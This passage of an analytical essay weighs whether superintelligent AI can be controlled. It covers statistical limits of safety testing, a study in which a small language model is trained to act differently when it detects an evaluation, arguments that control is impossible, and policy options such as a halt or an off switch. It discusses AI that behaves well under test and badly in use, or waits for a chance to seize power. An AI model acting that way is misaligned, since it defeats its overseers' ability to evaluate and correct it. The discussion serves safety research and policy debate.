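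Defenders of the claim that control will eventually fail could make it testable by adding a rate. If they said that the risk of losing control is at least 10% every year, 30 years of control would be strong evidence against them, because the chance of it lasting that long would be at most about 4%. Without a rate, only an argument could refute the claim. One example is a proof that the yearly risks of some design have a finite sum and that no single year's risk is 100%, together with good reason to think that the proof describes the real system.

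### A counterexample that takes minutes to check

In July 2026 mathematicians received a counterexample that nobody could reasonably dispute. It refuted the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939 and is about maps that use polynomial formulas to turn a list of n numbers into another list of n numbers. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how it stretches volume near each point. When this determinant is a non-zero constant, the map is reversible in a small region around every point. According to the conjecture, the map must then be reversible as a whole.

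Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes the casual post on X in which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a counterexample using the company's model Fable 5. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes it out in full. With u = 1 + xy, the map is

F(x, y, z) = (u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy), y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z)

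Its determinant is −2 everywhere, so it meets the conjecture's condition. Yet it sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0). One of them has x = y = 0 and z = −1/4. The other two share z = 13/2, with x = 1 and y = −3/2 in one case and both signs reversed in the other. The map is not reversible, because (−1/4, 0, 0) could have come from any of the three.

Tao calls this "an extremely quick verification". A reader can confirm the three points by hand and check the determinant with a brief calculation. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) gives a computer-checked verification dated 20 July, the day of the announcement. Finding the map was much harder than checking it. Tao thinks a brute-force search was very unlikely to find it, because more than a thousand coefficients of the determinant had to vanish, while a polynomial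 of this degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. The map refutes the conjecture in three or more dimensions, but the two-dimensional case is still open.

A controlled superintelligence might be just as hard to find and would be far harder to check, even if everybody agreed on what control meant. The formula for F determines what the map does to every point, while developers mostly have to judge a trained network by how it behaves in tests.

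### Three thousand tests without a failure

Suppose a laboratory tests a system n times and it never fails. If p is the chance of failure in each test and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians find an upper limit for p by asking how large it could be before a flawless record became a surprise. With the usual threshold of 5%, they solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which for large n gives

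p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n independent tests without a failure is about 3/n. For n = 3,000, the limit is about 1 in 1,000 (more precisely, 0.0998%). The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the tests have not established that. A system that people used a million times a day could still fail about a thousand times a day. To bring the limit down to one in a billion, the laboratory would need about three billion tests without a failure.

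The rule applies to years as well as tests. If the yearly risk of losing control is constant, 3,000 years without a loss would put the upper limit on that risk at about 0.1%. At that rate, control would still be more likely than not to fail within the next thousand years, so even a record that long could not establish that control would probably last.

The rule assumes that the tests are independent. Three thousand rewordings of one question may all succeed or fail for the same reason, in which case they provide little more evidence than a single test. The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use, because it limits the failure rate only under the conditions of the tests. If a system behaves differently when it recognises a test, a flawless record may be almost no evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

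### When a system can recognise a test

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, illustrates the problem with a simulated agent that has to cross a grid of 100 squares without stepping into lava. In every test layout, blue guardrails surround the bridge. In real use, they are present only half the time. One agent always avoids the lava. Another takes the safe path when it detects plenty of guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. Santos-Grueiro ran each agent 100,000 times under each set of conditions:

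| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes the shortcut when guardrails are missing | 0.008% | 48.381% |

The dangerous agent did slightly better in the tests, with 8 failures against 9. For 8 failures in 100,000 runs, the same reasoning as the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.014% on the failure rate. The failure rate in use was more than 3,000 times that limit. More tests with guardrails would have made the estimate more precise without bringing it any closer to the rate in use.

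Santos-Grueiro's theorem covers the general case. A policy is a complete rule for what a system does in each situation. If two policies agree in every situation the evaluation covers but differ somewhere else, each possible test result has the same probability under both, so nobody can use the results to tell which policy the system follows. If only one of the policies is aligned, passing the evaluation doesn't show that the system is aligned.

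The proof is short because the theorem assumes that two such policies exist. Given that assumption, the conclusion would follow even for a system that could not recognise tests, provided the tests left out the situations that matter. A system that can recognise tests makes the problem worse, because it can behave well in a test and badly in the same situation outside it, and adding more situations to the evaluation would not expose that.

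To show that a language model can follow such a policy, Santos-Grueiro trained a small one, Llama-3.2-3B, to give one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced real use. It gave the right label on every new prompt when the announcement was worded as in training. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcements, the model gave the right label in only 459 of 2,880 cases, and about two thirds of its answers contained no valid label. The experiment shows that a model can hide a second policy from one fixed evaluation. It gives no evidence that ordinary training produces such models, and a tester who varied the wording would have had reason to suspect this one.

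Testers can also try to make tests look like real use. Let I be the amount of information that the system's observations carry about whether it is in a test or in use, when both are equally likely beforehand. Santos-Grueiro shows that the probability of any action can differ between tests and use by at most

√(2I)

Here I is measured in nats, and complete knowledge of whether the system is being tested is about 0.69. If I is zero, the system behaves the same way in tests and in real use. If I is 0.005, the probability of a harmful action can differ between the two by at most 10 percentage points. To guarantee a difference of no more than 0.1 points, testers would have to reduce I to 0.0000005, which means hiding almost every sign of a test from a system that is better than they are at noticing such signs. They also can't safely stage every important situation, such as a real opportunity for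 a superintelligence to seize a country's power grid.

Some kinds of control are easier to recognise than alignment. Engineers who confine an AI behind a barrier can inspect the barrier and invite other people and programs to attack it, as OpenAI did with its new training environment in 2026. They do not need to know what the AI wants to do. But until someone builds a superintelligence, every available attacker will be weaker than the system the barrier has to hold. The engineers would need a reason to think the barrier works against stronger attackers too, such as a physical limit on what any signal from the computer can reach.

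### Counterexamples that nobody has to build

Some writers think the no-design claim can be shown to be false, or almost certainly false, without an experiment. One of their arguments rests on the number of possible minds. Yudkowsky holds that "artificial intelligence" covers an immense variety of possible designs, of which human minds are a tiny fraction. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* puts numbers on the argument. If designing a mind involves at least a billion choices between two options, there are at least 2^1,000,000,000 possible designs. Each is a chance for a claim about all designs to be false, and for a claim that at least one design has some property to be true.

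The number of possible designs has about 300 million digits. If each design had its own independent chance of being controllable, even a chance of 1 in 10^1000 would make a vast number of exceptions almost certain. But the chances are not independent if designs fail for a common reason. Conservation of energy, for instance, rules out perpetual motion for every arrangement of weights on a wheel. Because there are so many designs, anyone who claims that none is both superintelligent and controllable has to give a reason that covers them all. The size of the space doesn't show that they can't. Even if many designs are superintelligent and many are controllable, that doesn't guarantee that any design is both.

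Arbital adds that people can still make claims about most mind designs. Such claims matter in practice because a developer who builds a design that is easy to reach may get an uncontrollable system, even though a controllable design exists.

Another argument is meant to prove that an aligned superintelligence is possible, without describing how to build one. It starts from the best outcome that any team of up to ten billion people could bring about. The team would produce that outcome by responding to what they observed, and a big enough table could list the right response to every possible observation. A computer that followed the table would produce the same outcome. The conclusion is that at least one possible AI would serve people as well as the best human government could.

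Critics accept that such a table exists as a mathematical object but ask what makes it a superintelligence. By the same reasoning, somebody could call any method that produced the best outcome "superintelligence" and conclude that superintelligence can produce the best outcome. They also object that people want an AI to stay safe while it learns and changes, which is different from reaching one good state. Nobody could build the table, because it would need far more entries than the observable universe has atoms, even if each observation were a single message of 1,000 characters.

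A variant of the argument needs only programs that imitate individual humans, which seem far more feasible than the giant table. These programs would replace the members of a government, and eventually everybody with any influence, and no test could distinguish them from the people they imitate. According to the argument, if no single replacement makes a detectable difference, machines could end up running the world exactly as well as people would have. A very large and fast organisation of these programs might well count as superintelligent.

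But many undetectable differences can add up to a large one. If each replacement raised the chance of a disaster by one in a billion, no feasible test would detect the increase, yet ten billion replacements could make the disaster nearly certain. Anyone making the argument would have to show that the copies' errors cancel out or are small enough in total. Even if they succeeded, the argument would mainly support the possibility of alignment. Humans would no longer have control, because the machines would have replaced the people who might have overruled them.

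A simpler reply to the claim that aligned superintelligence contradicts itself is that if a system can do everything better than people, it can also restrain itself better, so great capability does not logically require harm. That seems right, and it counts against the claim that superintelligence is dangerous by definition. It doesn't show that anyone could build a system that restrains itself, or keep it that way as it changes.

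### Humans as the existing example

Humans are often cited as an existing counterexample. They are general intelligences, and most of them care about other people, which refutes the claim that a law of nature prevents a general intelligence from having human values. They don't refute the no-design claim, because they are not superintelligent and nobody designed them. They also show little about how hard alignment is, since human values are by definition the ones humans have.

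Others draw the opposite lesson from the same case. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* sets out the argument that evolution favoured humans who passed on their genes, yet humans do not generally try to pass on as many as they can, and many use contraception. So in the one known case where a process created general intelligence, the result did not pursue what the process had selected for. This is a warning about creating minds by selection, and developers do train AI by rewarding behaviour. But evolution had no intentions and could not examine a half-finished brain or change its method after a bad result. The case is therefore weak evidence about what careful designers could do, and no evidence that every possible design would fail.

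Both readings treat people's behaviour as if their values alone explained it. People also behave well because others can criticise, sue, arrest or outvote them. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that AI systems remain unconstrained by such social norms and institutions. A superintelligence might be entirely beyond their reach. The closest human comparison would be a ruler whom nobody could remove, and many such rulers have treated their subjects terribly. Human decency under ordinary conditions is therefore weak evidence of how a mind with similar values would behave if nobody could stop it.

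### Defining a counterexample away

Someone faced with a counterexample can always reply that it isn't the kind of thing the claim is about. The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied this reply in *Proofs and Refutations*, a dialogue first published in 1963 and 1964. In it, a class discusses another of Euler's conjectures, that for any polyhedron (a solid with flat faces), the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. One pupil protests that the hollow cube is a monster, not a real polyhedron, and offers a new definition that excludes it.

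Lakatos called this move monster-barring. It saves the formula, but the class learns nothing about why the formula holds for some solids and fails for others. He preferred to look for the step in the proof that fails for the exception. The proof his class examines removes one face from the solid and stretches the rest flat. That is impossible for the hollow cube, whose inner and outer surfaces are separate. Restricting the theorem to solids that can be flattened this way narrows the claim and explains the exception.

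In the debate about AI, Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, argues that superintelligence is uncontrollable by definition. The core of the argument is short:

1. A superintelligence is more intelligent than every human.
2. Anyone who limits what a superintelligence can do is at least as intelligent as it is.
3. So if humans limited one, some human would be at least as intelligent as it, which contradicts the first premise.

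The first premise is true by definition and the reasoning is valid, so the argument depends on the second premise, which doesn't follow from the meaning of "superintelligence" or "limit". Rudnick defends it by comparing control to a fair game of chess against AlphaZero, a program that no human can beat, and argues that the only way to win fairly is to be at least as good at chess. But the people who build an AI choose its hardware, its training and its connections to the world before it acts. A weak chess player who could arrange the pieces beforehand might well beat a master.

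Rudnick considers an example of a less intelligent creature controlling a more intelligent one. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps* makes infected ants climb a plant and bite down on a leaf in a spot that suits the fungus. Rudnick replies that this doesn't contradict the premise, which is only about superintelligences. The reply is logically correct, but it excludes the only cases anyone can observe, and Rudnick admits that the true reason superintelligences should be different is unknown. The proposed reason, that a superintelligence could foresee and avoid human attempts to limit it, is an empirical prediction and not part of the definition of superintelligence.

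Rudnick considers two further objections. People might give an AI a goal before it becomes superintelligent, and it might keep that goal as it improved itself. Or a superintelligence might agree to a human request. In either case humans would have limited something more intelligent than themselves. Rudnick responds by changing "limits" in the premise to "significantly limits", where a significant limitation is one that would not have existed without human intervention and that lasts as long as the AI does. Rudnick then says that neither example qualifies, because a cosmic ray might alter the AI's goal, or the AI might withdraw its consent.

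But that shows only that the limitation *might* not last. If an AI in fact kept the goal people gave it for as long as it existed, the limitation would be significant under Rudnick's own definition, and the second premise would be false. To exclude this case, Rudnick needs to require that people *know* the limitation will last. With that requirement, the argument supports at most a no-guarantee claim, which is weaker than Rudnick's conclusion that there is no possible world in which humans control a superintelligence.

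People can have good reasons to narrow a claim. Someone can sensibly require that control last for decades to be worth having, as long as they set that standard before seeing the proposed counterexample and accept that they are now defending a narrower claim. Crystallographers faced a similar choice about fivefold symmetry, and widened their definition of a crystal to include the exception. A definition is suspect if it changes each time a possible counterexample appears, with no independent reason for the change. Suppose people built a machine that designed medicines far better than any human and always stopped when told to. Critics could decline to call it superintelligent, or to call the arrangement control, but people would still have better medicines and a machine they could stop.

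Optimists can do the same thing. In the existence argument about the giant table, a device counts as superintelligent because it produces good outcomes, so a superintelligence of that kind cannot turn out badly. A company might likewise say after every accident that the system involved was not properly aligned. Its claim that aligned systems are safe could then never be wrong, but it also wouldn't help customers choose a system.

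### What one failure refutes

A controlled superintelligence would refute the claim that control is impossible, but a failure would not prove that claim. A particular system s is safe if it causes no serious harm in any situation it will meet, so one seriously harmful act shows that s is unsafe. A safe system is possible if at least one system meets this standard or would meet it. The harmful act therefore rules out s but not other systems.

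Testing remains valuable despite Santos-Grueiro's theorem because a single genuine failure proves that the failure rate is not zero. Three thousand successes, even under ideal conditions, are still consistent with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. A developer can learn more from one such failure than from another thousand successes, especially if it reveals a cause that other systems share.

As with the neutrinos at OPERA, somebody has to check that the failure is genuine and work out which assumption it refutes. The breach at OpenAI in September 2026 refuted the company's safety case for one training run, but not the claim that some arrangement could contain the same model. To refute that claim, somebody would have to show that a cause of failure is present in every possible arrangement.

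## How confident should anyone be, and what follows for decisions?

A proof can be free of mistakes and still leave its readers unsure of the conclusion, because they may doubt the assumptions that connect it to the world. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use a formula from probability theory to take such doubts into account. They were thinking of scientific reports that give some catastrophe a tiny probability. The figure in such a report is the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, and the argument might not be. If X is the event or claim in question, and A means that the argument about it is sound, then

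P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

where P(X | A) is the probability of X given A.

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. By the formula, the overall chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. The same problem applies to a report that calls the catastrophe impossible. P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, is then zero, but P(X), the overall chance, can still be above zero because the argument may be flawed.

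### A proof with four assumptions

The formula works equally well for the claim that control of AI is impossible. Let X be the no-design claim, and suppose somebody offers a proof of it that is 99.9% likely to be valid. Applying the proof to real AI takes four bridging assumptions, each with an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others. These numbers are only illustrative. The argument is sound if the proof is valid and all four assumptions are true, so

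P(A) = 0.999 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

If the argument is sound, X is certain. If it isn't, X might still be true for some other reason, and a reader might give that a 30% chance. Then

P(X) ≈ 1 × 0.41 + 0.3 × 0.59 ≈ 0.59

A proof that is almost certainly valid therefore justifies only about 59% confidence in its conclusion.

The 30% is there because a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. Before Brookhaven National Laboratory opened a new particle collider, physicists argued that it could not destroy the Earth, since cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in this argument. If such collisions did destroy planets, any surviving observers would be on a planet that had escaped by luck, and they would see much the same evidence. Tegmark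 and Bostrom repaired the argument using estimates of when planets formed and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion seems to have been right.

The result depends heavily on this figure, so two people who agree completely about a proof can still disagree widely about its conclusion. Raising the figure from 30% to 90% increases P(X) to about 94%, and lowering it to 5% reduces P(X) to about 44%.

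### What a machine-checked proof adds

Ord and colleagues divide the soundness of an argument into three parts. The background theory must be adequate (T), the model of the particular situation must be adequate (M), and the calculations must be correct (C):

P(A) = P(T) P(M | T) P(C)

In an impossibility proof about AI, the validity of the proof belongs under C and the bridging assumptions under T and M.

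Calculation errors are common enough to matter. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in roughly 1–2% of drug administrations. Ord and colleagues use this to estimate that careful scientists make about one mistake per thousand simple calculations. One safety analysis for the Brookhaven collider took about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

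A proof checker such as Lean can remove nearly all of this doubt. In the worked case, that would raise the probability that the proof is correct from 99.9% to almost 100%, and P(X) would rise by 0.03 percentage points. Evidence that instead raised just one of the four bridging assumptions from 80% to 95% would raise P(X) to 64%, and raising all four to 95% would bring it to 87%.

Machine checking contributed much more to the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because that hypothesis is purely mathematical and needs no bridging assumption. For a claim about AI, Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from a formal definition of control, but people still have to judge whether the definition fits what they mean by "control".

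Independent arguments can reduce the remaining doubt. A safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider at CERN gave three reasons not to worry that the machine would make a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Several physical theories imply that such a black hole would vanish almost at once. If it lasted, it would probably keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have revealed any danger from charged black holes. If both arguments failed, black holes that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

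In the worked case, adding a second, independent argument that was as likely to be sound as the first would leave a 35% chance that neither was sound. With the same 30% chance of X if both fail, P(X) would be about 76%. But many of the theorems about AI share an assumption, for example that a checker must handle arbitrary programs, and would all fail if it were false. Forty such theorems may therefore be little more convincing than the best one alone.

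### Two nuclear calculations

In 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer worried that an atomic explosion might start nuclear fusion in the air or the sea and burn up the planet. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, several scientists calculated that this could not happen. Fusion can spread only if it heats the surrounding air faster than the hot air loses energy. In a 1946 report, three Manhattan Project scientists compared the two rates. They did not know how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so they assumed a dangerously high reaction rate and found that the air would still lose energy faster than it gained it. They nevertheless recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

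In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck gave the public a different impression when she reported a conversation with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. By her account, he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, replied in the 1970s that there had never been such a figure: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

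In the formula's terms, Bethe was talking about P(X | A), which was zero. Anyone deciding whether to test the first bomb needed P(X), which includes the chance that the physicists had made a mistake. Bethe was right about the physics, and later work has made a mistake much less likely. Lawrence Livermore Laboratory re-examined the question in the 1970s, and its director reported that ignition was "completely impossible" even with bombs of unrealistically high yield.

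In 1979 two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, also calculated that a bomb of 20 million megatons could ignite the oceans if they contained twenty times as much deuterium, or heavy hydrogen, as they do. The largest bomb anyone has exploded yielded about 50 megatons. Physicists can therefore say roughly how far the Earth is from catching fire, but nobody can yet make a similar estimate of how far a superintelligence would be from being controllable.

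Los Alamos made a far worse prediction for Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, scientists expected 6 to 7 megatons and got 15, and fallout spread over 7,000 square miles. National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* describes the evacuation of more than 230 people from three atolls, one of which became uninhabitable. A Japanese fisherman whose boat was caught in the fallout died.

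Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, say that the usual explanation is false. That explanation is that the designers treated lithium-7, one of two forms of lithium in the bomb's fuel, as inert, when fast neutrons can turn it into tritium, a fuel for fusion. Ord and colleagues use this supposed mistake as their dramatic example of a model that left something out. Modern computer codes at Los Alamos show that lithium-7 contributed little to the yield, and a colleague at Livermore got similar results with that laboratory's codes.

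The story seemed plausible because, between March and July 1954, measured and estimated values for tritium production from lithium-7 rose more than sixfold. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other fault in the calculations, perhaps in the equations for how the bomb's materials behave under extreme conditions. They think nobody may ever fully understand the cause.

Castle Bravo is still a good example of a serious calculation that went wrong. It also shows that experts can be mistaken for decades about which assumption was at fault. The four assumptions in the worked case are only the ones somebody wrote down, and there may be others. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, about a hundredth of the modern figure. He left out heat from radioactivity because nobody had discovered it, so he could not have listed it among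 his doubtful assumptions.

The ignition calculation also had to establish less than the Castle Bravo calculation. To rule out ignition, physicists needed to know only which of two rates was larger, and they could use pessimistic values wherever they were unsure. The designers of Castle Bravo had to predict the yield itself, so an error in either direction would make the prediction wrong. An impossibility argument about AI would deserve more confidence if it had a margin of safety like the ignition calculation's, and still held if people had much better tools or the standard for control were much lower. The argument from undecidability has little margin, because it doesn't apply to a gatekeeper that is allowed to refuse some harmless programs.

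### Who has to prove what?

Yampolskiy objects that research on controlling advanced AI assumes the problem can be solved, though nobody has shown that it can. He says computer scientists normally check that a problem is not of an unsolvable kind before investing in solving it. In announcing his later book, the publisher Taylor & Francis quotes him on the assumption that control is possible: "there is no evidence for that, no proof".

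But the lack of a proof that something is possible does not prove that it is impossible. Until 2002 nobody had proved that a computer could always determine in polynomial time whether a number is prime. Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena then proved it with an algorithm that does so. Other researchers had worked on the problem for decades without knowing whether they could succeed. The first proof that a problem has a solution is often a solution itself, so people who refused to do research without such a proof might never get one.

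Yampolskiy's 2022 paper says in its introduction that the control problem is not solvable, but in the next section it says that nobody knows the problem's status "with any degree of confidence". The more cautious statement fits the evidence better.

Yampolskiy's demand for proof is more reasonable when it concerns building a superintelligence. Neuroscience News' *Can AI Be Controlled?* reports his warning that people should not develop AI without proof that they can control it. Drug companies similarly have to show that a drug is safe enough before they sell it, and a regulator can reject a drug without claiming that no safe drug could exist. In the same way, it is up to developers to show that their system is safe and up to Yampolskiy to show that no system could be, and neither has done so for superintelligence.

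Yampolskiy quotes with approval Yudkowsky's advice to study a challenge in the best available technical detail before declaring it impossible, especially when the stakes are high. Yudkowsky thinks the problem of building a friendly AI is more likely to be solvable than not, but that people may not get around to solving it in time.

If researchers wrongly decided that control was impossible, they would stop looking for a method, and anyone who built a superintelligence anyway would have no way to control it. The opposite mistake is also dangerous, because a company that is sure somebody will find a method in time has less reason to wait for one before building a superintelligence.

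### Building and research need different levels of confidence

A decision not to build a superintelligence requires much less confidence in impossibility than a decision to stop looking for ways to control one. Suppose building it now would bring a gain G if people kept control and a loss of kG if they lost it, and let q be the chance that they lose it. The expected result is better than not building only if

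(1 − q)G > qkG, which means q < 1/(1 + k)

If the loss would be 99 times as large as the gain, q has to be below 1%. A person who thinks there is a 59% chance that control is impossible would refuse to build, and so would a person who is sure control is possible but thinks the first attempt has a 5% chance of failing.

This calculation leaves out the harm that waiting could do. Some people might die of diseases that a superintelligence could have cured, or a less careful rival might build one first. The possible deaths favour an earlier attempt, while a rival's progress could favour either joining the race or trying to stop everyone. Whether control is possible matters most for deciding how long to wait. If it is, research can lower q until building becomes worth the risk, but otherwise q will stay high however long people wait.

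Ellen also thinks there would be enough reason to move resources from control research to stopping the development of artificial general intelligence if other researchers verified an argument that control must eventually fail and its premises were well tested. In a footnote to *Designing for perpetual control*, Ellen argues that people cannot stake humanity on a "shred of hope" that a fundamental law of physics is false, and calls it a nitpick to say that nobody can be 100% certain.

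Ellen is right that a one-in-a-million chance of control would be a terrible reason to build a superintelligence. But doubts that small are appropriate for a law like the conservation of energy, and nobody has verified an argument about AI to that standard. In the worked case, the chance that some design is controllable is still 41%. At those odds, abandoning control research would be a serious loss, especially if some developers kept building. People can support both a halt and continued research, since a halt would give researchers more time.

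The formula should also make people doubt claims that an AI system is safe. Suppose a company's safety case puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a 10% chance that the safety case is flawed and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall chance is then about one in a thousand. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that amounts to about eight million expected deaths.

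OpenAI's safety case for its September 2026 training run turned out to be flawed, so a 10% chance of a flaw is not an excessive estimate. Ord and colleagues calculated that limiting expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider to 1,000 would require keeping the risk from flawed safety arguments below about 1.5 in 10 million.

### A halt without an impossibility claim

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence. In *The Problem*, MIRI says it expects that AI can in principle be built without the defects it fears, so it does not accept the no-design claim. But it regards this as a long-term hope, and its research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not act aggressively soon.

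MIRI's argument is about how developers now work. They train AI systems without understanding what goes on inside them, and training shapes a system's behaviour without reliably giving it the intended goals. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could behave well until it had a chance to seize power, so developers might not get a second attempt. MIRI wants the halt to last at least until scientists agree that people can build a superintelligence without destroying themselves, which it thinks could take several generations of researchers. Scientists could agree on this without a proof of safety, so the halt could end without one.

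For the near term, MIRI asks for an "off switch", the ability to shut down or ban frontier AI projects. Governments would track the relevant computer hardware, confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agree in advance who could order a shutdown. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, MIRI's Malo Bourgon told Canadian legislators that building an off switch means having the option to shut down AI development if the political will exists, not actually shutting it all down.

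People can support that option without sharing MIRI's pessimism. *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025), for instance, strongly endorses the off switch but somewhat disagrees with a long halt. Even a 5% chance that the world will need to stop AI development quickly is a good reason to prepare, provided governments can prevent abuse of the new powers.

Großmann objects to waiting for someone to solve alignment, because this treats alignment as a problem with a permanent solution. People disagree about what they want, their values change, and AI systems may help change them. Systems that are each aligned may still do harm together. Großmann therefore sees safety as continual risk management, in which developers and public institutions monitor AI's effects, reconsider which uses to restrict, and hold people responsible for the systems they deploy. Waiting for a solution that may never come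 could delay measures people need now.

This view relies on a version of the no-guarantee claim. Großmann accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified goals under restricted conditions. Continual management suits harms that people can survive and correct, such as AI agents flooding a public office with applications. It protects much less against the failure MIRI fears, in which the people who would correct it are dead or powerless. But the two approaches can share some tools. MIRI suggests that governments could also use an off switch for smaller accidents, such as bots spreading misinformation during a health emergency.

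### When a safety test becomes a permanent ban

Instead of a halt, governments could require developers to prove that a superintelligence is safe before they build it. If proof means certainty about how the system will behave in the open world, the no-guarantee claim implies that no developer could ever comply. The rule would then be a permanent ban, even on a system that people could control, and even if legislators expected some developers to pass the test.

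If proof means only a mathematical demonstration that the system's outputs meet a written specification, a developer could satisfy the rule far too easily by writing a weak specification and proving that the system meets it.

A more useful rule would set a maximum risk and include the chance that the developer's own argument is wrong. Aviation regulators already expect catastrophic failures of an aircraft's systems to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody knows how to produce comparable evidence for a superintelligence, so a strict limit on risk would work as a ban today. Unlike a demand for certainty, the limit would stop being a ban if researchers learned how to produce that evidence.

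The table shows how far each policy depends on an impossibility claim.

| Policy | What would justify it | Impossibility claim it needs |
|---|---|---|
| End control research and work only on prevention | Near-certainty that control would fail | No-design, or not-forever with failure expected soon |
| Ban superintelligence permanently | A risk that research can never make acceptable | No-design would be enough, but a lasting distrust of developers might be too |
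| Halt until scientists agree it is safe to proceed (MIRI) | Extremely high stakes and no reliable method today | Only no-known-method |
| Build an off switch | A realistic chance that people will need to stop AI development | None |
| Require proof of safety before building | High stakes and a standard that a safe system could meet | None, but no-guarantee makes the rule a permanent ban if proof means certainty |
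| Monitor AI continually and hold deployers responsible (Großmann) | Failures that people can detect and survive | None, though no-guarantee strengthens the case |
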